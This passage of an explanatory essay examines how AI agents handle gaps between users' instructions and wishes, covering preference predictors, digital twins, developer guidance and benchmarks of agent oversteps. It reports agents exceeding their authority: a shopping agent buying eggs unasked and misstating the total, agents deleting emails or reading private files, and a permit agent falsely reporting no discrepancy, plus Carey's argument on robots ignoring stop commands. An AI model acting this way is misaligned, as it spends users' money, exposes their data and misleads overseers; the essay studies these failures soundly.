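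The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, even though the couples had often lived together for decades. But always guessing the most common answer is also fairly accurate. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey programme, 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation, so a program that always answered "resuscitate" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The samples are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that machine learning produced five or six more correct answers per hundred people than a program with no information about any of them.

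The same figure shows how a partner could predict less accurately than the models. By the arithmetic above, a partner who assumed the other person shared their preference would be right about 55 per cent of the time if the two preferences were unrelated. Couples' preferences are surely more alike than that, but partners would have to overcome this disadvantage before their knowledge of each other gave them an advantage over the models.

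*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by October 2025, despite nearly two decades of proposals. The paper attributes this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. Like many advance directives, a predictor that computes a few general preferences does not account for the setting, the time available or the people involved in the decision. A doctor treating a severe brain injury has to decide within hours, while the outlook keeps changing, and gains little from hearing that the patient is 70 per cent likely to want resuscitation.

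### Predicting them from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to meet the objection that population-based predictors rely on impersonal information. It would be a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, further trained (or "fine-tuned") on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model about treatments as if they were asking the patient.

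The proposal drew more than fifteen published responses. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer them, while acknowledging that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a full prototype. Several critics doubt that language models are reliable enough, since changing the politeness or wording of a question can change the answer. Earp and colleagues reply that engineers can reduce this sensitivity and that the way a question is put also sways human surrogates. They point to Starke and colleagues' predictor as an encouraging start, and note that two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had been among the sceptics. The predictor's success only partly supports their proposal, because it learned from survey answers and not from anything the patients had written.

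Earp and colleagues also consider how to test such a predictor, since a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm its answer. Even if he recovers, the illness may have changed his views. They recommend testing predictors as researchers already test surrogates, on people who can still answer. They would also test them on people close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose it. Some uncertainty would remain, but relatives' predictions are uncertain too, so they think the fair question is which method does better.

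Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails whatever the patient's messages contain. If they include a clear statement about the treatment, his family can read it, and they learn more from the original than from the model, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and whether he was joking. If they contain nothing relevant, the model still produces an answer in his style, but bases it on patterns among people in general. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Its prediction might be right about the patient, but it would rest on the same kind of evidence that the population-based predictor uses, even though it would sound like him.

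Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's messages instead. The program would find relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, and the family and doctors would decide what they mean. If the search found nothing relevant, they would be able to see that.

The argument assumes that a person has either made a clear statement or left no relevant evidence, which seems too strict. A man may never have mentioned dialysis but have shown in hundreds of small remarks how much he hates depending on other people. No single remark would settle whether he would want dialysis, and a search might miss these remarks. A good predictor could weigh them together, though present systems may not be able to.

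*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of that person's choices brought little or no consistent improvement in predicting the rest. A much simpler statistical model, fitted to the same 20 choices, was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also be undecided. The choices therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to use, although some of what the simple model learned may have been preferences that most people share.

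Other tests are more favourable to language models. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 correctly predicted an average of 70.5 per cent of choices between two treatments. With only five sample choices to learn from, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Ten samples raised this to 64 per cent, and more than ten helped little. However, the patients were synthetic and may have chosen more consistently than real ones would.

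A team at the National University of Singapore is building a predictor that learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios, so it doesn't need an archive of their messages. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. If people see the system's answer before they settle on their own, a well-argued suggestion can persuade those who were undecided, so agreement can overstate how accurately the system predicts their wishes. The team intends the system to show the values behind each recommendation, which should help people notice when it has their values wrong but could also make it more persuasive.

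### Digital twins

Predictors of treatment choices are one kind of digital twin, an AI model that uses data about one person to answer or choose as that person would. Companies already sell digital twins for market research, and some developers hope the twins will negotiate or work on people's behalf. An assistant that relied on a model of Mara to buy her ticket would be using a digital twin.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported the best-known success in 2024. They interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as that person. The participants also took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The models matched about 69 per cent of a person's answers, while people matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The widely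 quoted result of 85 per cent is the first figure divided by the second.

Dividing the model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody can expect a model to predict answers that people give partly at random. But the model predicted about 69 per cent of answers correctly, not 85 per cent. A person's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone says yes to a question on eight days out of ten, varying at random. Her answers on two separate days will match 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time.

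Models given only a few demographic facts about each person scored about 71 per cent on the same adjusted scale, so the interviews added roughly 14 points. Earp and colleagues cite Park's study as a reason to expect that language models can learn medical preferences too. Marchegiani objects that Park's models were given the whole interview transcript when they answered, whereas the proposed medical predictor would only be trained on the patient's writings and would probably do worse.

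*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises a further doubt about the 85 per cent figure. Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far the interviews had already covered the topics of the survey questions. If someone has already talked about taxes in the interview, for example, his answer to a survey question about them is easier to predict.

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They used AI twins of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm, and asked the same people and their twins the same new questions. The studies included 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes.

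Accuracy in this test is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, they differ by one point out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' answers to each question. It is near 1 if the twins give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers, and near 0 if the two sets of answers are unrelated.

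| What the model had | Accuracy | The same error on a seven-point scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.145 |
| nothing about the person | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.080 |
| no model, random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, a model given a person's answers to two and a half hours of questions came less than a tenth of a point closer to her actual responses than a model told nothing about her. The difference between the full twin and the one with only demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra data did help the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

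Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none gave better overall results than the GPT-4.1 twins. The highest correlation they obtained with any version was 0.232.

### How a model can be accurate and know nobody

The table seems contradictory because a model with no information about a person has an accuracy of 0.734. A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose ten people rate, from 1 to 5, how happy they would be for an assistant to change their train whenever a meeting moves. Six answer 4, two answer 5, one answers 3, and Mara, who often has a second reason for her trips, answers 1.

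A model with no information about any of them predicts 4 every time. It is exactly right about six people and one point out for three more. It is three points out for Mara, the one person who would be upset if an assistant acted on its answer. The errors total six points over ten people, an average of 0.6. The scale has a range of four points, so by Peng and colleagues' measure the model's accuracy is 1 − 0.6/4, or 0.85. A company could truthfully advertise it as 85 per cent accurate, although it gives everyone the same answer.

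A model that gives everyone the same answer can't show how people differ, and correlation reveals this failure where average error can hide it. Correlation can also improve while average error stays the same. Peng and colleagues describe two people of similar background who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins that have only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with fuller data might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are wrong by one point, but the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

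The correlation also depends on how it is calculated. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but they compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A model can do well on that test by knowing what most people prefer, for example that they like holidays more than going to the dentist. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and measured whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

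In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both accuracy and correlation. Over 17 decision-making tasks, the twins' accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, depending on the model. Correlations between each person's set of answers and their twin's were medium to large. But across people on single questions, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. In a separate personality test, twins given a small set of relevant facts about a person did nearly as well as twins given everything the researchers had, so the relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount.

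The arithmetic behind relatives' projection of their own wishes may also explain a result in Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues' *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave Americans and the model GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories, which differed in things like income and length of life, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, even though the model had no information about the individuals. If 70 per cent of people prefer one of the lives, a model that picks the popular one agrees with 70 per cent of them, whereas two people chosen at random agree only 58 per cent of the time.

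### The people whom predictors get most wrong

A predictor that leans towards the typical answer makes its worst mistakes about unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, measured this with 125 Facebook users who had completed a personality test. Four language models each read every user's posts and answered a 60-question personality test as if they were that user. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits.

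GPT-4's average error on openness, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. Two smaller models that had read none of the posts had an average error of 0.47, because their default answers suited this group, who were mostly very open. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest real openness scores and about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, for whom random scores would have been more accurate. Giving the models more of a user's posts did not reliably help.

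All four models are now old, and the smaller ones are far less capable than the models people use as assistants. But Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. Their twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

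Twins' answers also tend to be more sensible than those of the people they represent. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, although refusing is more dangerous. Among twins from the five models with reported rates, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent refused. In another task, every model chose the option most likely to win, compared with 30 per cent of people. Peng and colleagues found similar patterns, and their twins also showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked.

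Erring towards the reasonable answer is worrying in an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because the person is most likely to surprise it when she has a habit, loyalty or dislike that a sensible outsider wouldn't guess. A digital twin that adjusts these to be more reasonable is no longer predicting her wishes and comes closer to giving advice about her interests.

### Predicting a response to news

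None of these studies tests the kind of prediction Mara's assistant has to make, which is what a person will do after giving an instruction and then learning something that undermines it.

Some researchers have asked patients whether they would want resuscitation, told them the odds of survival, and then asked again. In a 1994 study by Donald Murphy and colleagues, 41 per cent of older patients wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped during an acute illness. After they learned how few such patients leave hospital alive, 22 per cent still wanted it. The information was relevant to all of them, yet about half of those who had wanted resuscitation kept to their answer. Nobody tested whether a relative or a program could have predicted which patients would change their minds. The patients were also answering an interviewer, and they may change such an answer more readily than an instruction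 they have already given to someone.

Zhang and Ma had AI models predict answers that people had given at different stages of the coronavirus pandemic, and told the models the date and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it did not consistently improve their predictions. This hints that giving an AI system current news may not be enough for it to predict how a change in events affects a particular person's wishes.

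A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could record real instructions to an assistant and wait until events made some of them out of date. Before telling the principal what had changed, they would have the assistant predict what she would now choose and whether she would mind its acting without asking. Then they would tell her and let her decide. This would remove most of the obstacles that Earp and colleagues describe, because a competent principal can say what she wants. The researchers would need to compare the assistant's score with that of a program that always gave the usual answer, such as rebooking the train when the meeting moves, and report separately on people like Mara, for whom the usual answer is wrong.

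## What do AI agents do when an instruction and the user's apparent wish diverge?

Nobody has tested how well an assistant predicts the way news like the organiser's email changes a person's wishes, but companies already sell agents that read email and spend money. Developers have had to tell these agents how far to go beyond a user's words, and researchers have begun to count how often the agents go too far.

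### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

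OpenAI also ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Its own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page or somebody's email, has no authority unless someone in the chain grants it. The model should normally ignore an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later message of the same rank contradicts it or makes it irrelevant, or if it appears to be a mistake.

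Under these rules, the organiser's email cannot cancel Mara's instruction, because the organiser is not in the chain. If Mara herself had written "the meeting's on Thursday now", that might have made the Tuesday booking irrelevant. It is less clear whether her instruction counts as mistaken, since she said what she meant but was relying on an old date. Even if that lets the assistant set the instruction aside, it does not authorise the assistant to buy a different ticket.

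OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles that the company added for agents in September 2025. An agent should act within a scope of permitted actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones.

"Implicit agreement" could be a loophole if an agent stretches it from tacit consent, which the user has actually given, to hypothetical consent, which the user would have given if asked. The agreed scope would then expand to fit the agent's guesses. The comparison with a consultant favours the narrower reading, since consultants can't normally bill for work that the client didn't order but would have if asked.

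OpenAI lets a user's inferred wishes override its lowest-ranking defaults, which it calls guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. This is much safer than changing Mara's ticket based on an inference, because it overrides a default set by OpenAI rather than an instruction from the user.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the announcement, the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. It also clarified how models should use judgement in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction.

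In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If a plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the user's final decision. Anthropic relies more on judgement, suggesting that Claude consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position, while OpenAI puts more weight on who has authority and what the user agreed to. Under both approaches, the agent should tell Mara that the meeting has moved and let her choose.

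### A dozen eggs for $31.43

An agent may not follow such guidance, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. One of its first agents, Operator, worked in its own web browser and was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. Geoffrey Fowler's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a case in which Operator acted without that confirmation.

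Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address and access to his grocery delivery accounts, where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

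A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. It had added a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, bringing the total to $31.43. It told him only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it occasionally failed to ask for confirmation.

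Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them, and he describes the task as a simple research request. One could defend the purchase by saying that people who look for eggs to be delivered usually want eggs, but it wasn't a good fit even for a user who did. Fowler had asked for the cheapest, and Operator paid more than twice Mercato's price per dozen, plus extra for priority.

Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that, under the law of agency, human agents have implied authority to do what they reasonably understand to be necessary for a task. Someone who has to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier if the principal hasn't named one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Finding out what eggs cost doesn't require buying any, so the defender could hardly use implied authority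 to justify Operator's purchase.

Riedl and Desai use eggs to illustrate a different difficulty. They imagine a user who sends an agent to buy groceries during a bird flu outbreak, when it has to weigh high prices against coming back without a staple food. The user wants eggs but hasn't said how much to pay for them, so the agent has to decide that itself. Fowler's agent didn't face this decision, because he hadn't asked it to buy anything.

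Operator may have inferred that Fowler wanted the eggs, or it may have followed the usual steps of a shopping website to the end. Fowler could reconstruct only some of what it did and found no clear reason for the purchase, so the incident doesn't show that Operator acted on a guess about his wishes.

### Counting oversteps

Zhang and colleagues, who describe the agent that deleted Emily's emails, also built AuthorizationBench, a test of how often agents go beyond their instructions. They started with 44 real cases of this and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping, finance and healthcare. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools. These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs.

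Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the results that count as completing the task, and the actions that count as overstepping. A contract for Mara's case might contain the instruction "book the 9:10 to Leeds on Tuesday", one acceptable result (a seat in her name on that train) and one forbidden action (buying a ticket for another day). The agent never sees the list of forbidden actions and nothing prevents it from taking them, but it can always finish the task without them. Afterwards, another AI model reads the record of the run and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it overstepped.

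A human checked 100 runs and agreed with the AI judge in 97 of them about whether the agent had overstepped. In one of the three disagreements, a user had asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond permission to send dates, while the AI judge classified the additions as context. Even with a written contract, it is still hard to decide how narrowly to read an instruction.

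Agents overstepped 19.2 per cent of the time overall. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with both models run at high effort in the same harness. Agents overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, so completing it did not mean they had shown restraint. Results also varied between attempts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of cases.

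They also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would cause such harm and 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. People presumably object more to harmful oversteps, so an agent that held back whenever it expected an objection should have shown a larger gap. This suggests that most of these agents paid little attention to how the user would react.

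Greater reasoning effort made no overall difference either. Agents overstepped in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs when the pressure was ordinary, such as a tedious official procedure with an easy shortcut beside it. The rate was 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious text that told the agent to overstep or misled it about its authority. Perhaps developers have trained their models to resist attacks more than to resist convenience.

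### Agents that asked the user

The agents could message the user at any point, and they did so before finishing the task in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference was in the same direction for every model and harness, and it remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

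This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may have had boundaries that were easy to notice, and an agent that notices a boundary is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 143 of its 1,716 runs and overstepped in three of them, compared with about 21 per cent of the rest. Asking alone is unlikely to have made so large a difference. A stronger test would make agents ask in a random half of the runs.

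However, asking in time may help more than the figures suggest, because an agent can count as having consulted the user even if it asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked its first question only after overstepping. For example, an agent might delete Emily's emails and then ask her whether to delete more.

The users in these runs also differed from real ones because another AI model played them from a script. It accepted anything within the contract and refused anything on the forbidden list, whatever reasons the agent gave. Real people sometimes approve actions they didn't request, as Yan's participants did for two thirds of those they saw. If an agent told a scripted Mara that the meeting had moved, she would refuse the Thursday ticket because the script doesn't let her extend her original instruction, even though the real Mara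 would have asked for both tickets.

### Vague requests and the cost of leaving something out

An agent can also overstep just by reading data. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AuthorizationBench, studied agents that retrieve more private data than a request needs. For example, a banking agent asked to check a user's balance might also fetch her transaction history and card details.

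OverAct has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and travel. The researchers wrote each underlying request in precise, moderate and vague versions that all needed the same minimum set of lookups. They read the requests literally, so they counted any lookup beyond that set as excess. All seven models tested made excess lookups, about 0.7 per request on average. Precise requests led to almost no excess, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times as many lookups as necessary.

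To explain this pattern, the researchers treat each lookup as a bet. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the request requires the lookup. The expected loss is *p* times the loss from skipping a necessary lookup if the agent skips it, and (1 − *p*) times the loss from making an unnecessary lookup if the agent makes it. Making the lookup is the better bet when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the loss from skipping a necessary lookup divided by the loss from making an unnecessary one.

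If the two mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is one half, so the agent makes only the lookups that are probably necessary. If missing something is nine times as bad as an unnecessary lookup, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the agent makes many lookups that are probably unnecessary. Suppose a user asks, "What's my current balance?" The agent might estimate a 2 per cent chance that she needs her transaction history, so it doesn't fetch it. If she asks, "How are things with my account?", the estimate might rise to 30 per cent. That is well above the threshold, so the agent fetches the history even though she probably doesn't need it.

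The researchers offer this as an interpretation and did not measure what any model treats as a drawback. Their other results are consistent with it. Making the models' output more or less random had no clear effect on the excess, and giving the models more tools increased it only up to a point. Other explanations could probably account for the same results.

An agent can estimate the probability correctly and still apply the rule badly. An unnecessary action has downsides for the user, including her annoyance at losing a decision she wanted to make herself, and an agent that ignores them will act on weaker guesses than she would like. The rule also leaves out the option of asking her, which changes the calculation.

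In OverAct, people rated 340 of the extra lookups. They considered 71.2 per cent unwanted, 17.0 per cent neutral and 11.8 per cent wanted. For precise requests, 93.3 per cent were unwanted and none were wanted. For vague requests, 63.9 per cent were unwanted and 15.6 per cent were wanted. People who make vague requests may be somewhat more likely to welcome extra help, but an agent that assumed they wanted it would still usually be wrong. The raters were judging for imagined users, so their own tastes may have affected the results.

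Having the model restate the user's intention before acting did not reduce the excess lookups, which suggests that misunderstanding the request was not the main problem. Asking it to justify each planned lookup from the user's words raised the number of lookups on moderate and vague requests from 2.28 to 2.42 times the minimum. Telling it to remove any lookup it couldn't justify reduced the figure to 1.74. Apparently a model can find a reason why a user might want almost anything, so a plausible explanation from an agent is weak evidence that it has understood the user.

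### More capable models

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* and found that better models were worse at staying within their authority. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The contact record is enough to write it, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

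Five of the 13 models completed more than 90 per cent of tasks, and those five overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
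| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Llama-4-Maverick's low rate of overstepping probably reflects how little it got done. Ministral completed fewer tasks than the Qwen and Claude models but completed the most without overstepping. Most tasks didn't require overstepping, since at least one run succeeded within bounds in 86 per cent of them. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, because the largest Qwen model overstepped less than the much smaller one in the table.

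These rates do not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, and Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They normally kept a task only if an agent took an unauthorised shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, ran half of those trials, so the selection favoured tasks on which it goes wrong. A person who checked 20 of the finished tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them.

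But in AuthorizationBench, which used newer models, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about as many tasks as any other model while overstepping least, so a capable agent doesn't have to overstep more, even though it finds more opportunities to do so.

### Whether the user would have approved

These rates don't measure how often agents act on an inferred wish, or how often the user would have been pleased. OverAct distinguishes what a user's words authorise from what she would prefer, and both from what workplace or regulatory rules allow. Emily's words did not authorise the deletions, but she might have wanted them. A user's words can also authorise something she would not want. For example, a user who tells an agent to email all her clients would be horrified if it emailed the one who is suing her.

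The three benchmarks define overstepping in different ways, and only one includes any ratings of what people would want.

| Benchmark | What counts as overstepping | Evidence of what users would want |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | actions on a list drawn from a real case | a scripted user who refuses everything on the list |
| OverAct | lookups that the literal request doesn't need | ratings of 340 extra lookups |
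| Authorization Drift Benchmark | actions outside professional norms or the system's policy | no separate measure |

It is also hard to establish why an agent overstepped from a record of what it did. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched other folders, read a private finance file, and was still searching when it ran out of steps. This looks more like a search that went too far than a judgement about what the user would have liked. Other tasks include a tempting shortcut or bury an important limit in many documents. An agent that oversteps in these cases may have no view about the user's wishes.

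Zhang and colleagues' view that the agent wronged Emily anyway is a good reason to count every overstep as a failure. The missing information would still be useful, because users deciding how much leeway to give an agent would want to know whether they would have welcomed one in ten of its unrequested actions or nine in ten.

Most of the oversteps these researchers describe also add something to the task, such as an extra lookup, a deleted email or a message to a forum. Buying a Thursday ticket when Mara asked for a Tuesday one replaces what she requested. An agent that rarely makes unnecessary additions might still be too ready to make replacements, or the reverse.

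### Obeying an instruction that is out of date

An assistant that read the organiser's email, said nothing and bought the Tuesday ticket would get full marks under the contract for Mara's case, because it would have produced the result she asked for and done nothing on the forbidden list. But it would have spent her money without telling her the one fact that might have changed her mind.

Two of the 14 kinds of pressure in AuthorizationBench can produce something close to this failure, in which an agent oversteps by continuing as before. In one, an old instruction still seems to apply, but the agent can find a fact showing that circumstances have changed. In the other, the instruction stays the same, but social cues show that carrying it out would now be inappropriate. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison combines these tasks with other ordinary pressures, so it doesn't show how often agents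 persist with an outdated instruction.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, describe an agent at a building-permit office that obeyed when the records gave it good reason to stop. According to a summary, one building had passed all its inspections, and the requester wanted to keep the paperwork moving. The agent checked the original records and found that the building still needed another fire-safety inspection. When the requester told it not to turn this into a full review, it reported that it had found no discrepancy that would block the permit. On the next request it closed the file, although its rules forbade this while the inspection was outstanding.

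Across 1,072 scenarios and 12 models, Jia and colleagues' AI judges rated an average of 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe. This figure doesn't measure how often agents follow bad instructions, because the scenarios also cover many other kinds of failure. The requester was also an AI model whose task was to push the agent into a mistake, and it would not have changed the request on hearing about the inspection. A sincere official who had read only the summary might well have changed it. The agent didn't need to guess what such a person would want, because it could have reported what the records said and waited for an answer.

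Researchers could study real instructions that were later overtaken by events, as they would to test an assistant's predictions, and count how often the agent carried out an outdated instruction and failed to mention what had changed.

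## When does departing do better than obeying or asking?

An agent can do more harm by departing from a sound instruction than by carrying out an outdated one, which may waste its principal's money. One way to choose between obeying and departing is to work out which policy leaves the principal better off on average. Milli and colleagues did this in 2017 for a robot that may disobey orders, and they used the result to argue formally for letting it disobey.

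### A robot that may disobey

In each round of their model, a human orders an action, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. Both are trying to get the best result for the human, but only she knows exactly what she wants. Each action has features, such as the price and arrival time of a train, and she gives each feature a weight. The robot estimates these weights from her orders. She sometimes orders the wrong thing, though she is less likely to make a large mistake than a small one.

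Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the reward it can expect from its own choice, minus the reward it would get by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage.

Their first theorem is that the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage. It can always take the action the human ordered, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to do better. If it has the right model of the human, those expectations are correct on average. Their third theorem is that always obeying is best only if the human is perfectly rational, meaning she always orders the best available action.

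Suppose a woman orders decaf from a coffee robot every evening for two months, and then one evening presses the button for a double espresso. If the robot has data on how often people press the wrong button, it may correctly infer that she still wants decaf. If it always obeyed, it would serve the espresso and she would sleep badly.

Mara is rational in the ordinary sense, but she would count as irrational in this model because a Tuesday ticket alone is no longer the best thing to order. Her mistake comes from an email she hasn't read, whereas the human in the model makes random slips. The robot in the model also can't ask questions. The theorems therefore show that departing can do better than blind obedience, but not that it can do better than sending Mara a message.

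A robot eventually gains more by disobeying a human who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to achieve that gain because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

### When the robot has the wrong model

Suppose the woman wanted the espresso for a guest. A robot whose model doesn't include guests can only interpret her order as a mistake, so it makes decaf. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model was missing features the human cares about obeyed less than it should, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Mara's sister is another example of a missing feature.

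Adding irrelevant features to its model makes the robot more obedient, because they give it more ways to make sense of an order. In the simulations, a robot with these features still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few, and that robots should err towards obedience until their models improve.

They also suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it estimates that another action would be better, and records whether each order is consistent with its model. If many are not, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

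*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats them as the same action and always carries out the worse one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly during the trial period, and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. A booking agent could have this fault if its software didn't distinguish refundable tickets from non-refundable ones. It would correctly predict that Mara wants the 9:10, and then buy her a non-refundable ticket.

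Carey's broader objection is that the first theorem assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. In one example, a robot has a 10 per cent chance of a programming error that makes a large loss look like a large gain. In half of those cases, it ignores the human's order and she loses 50 points. This lowers her expected score by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, her expected score is negative whatever she orders. If the robot has to stop whenever she tells it to, her expected score is 0.9. Carey therefore wants the stop command to work independently of the robot's beliefs about her.

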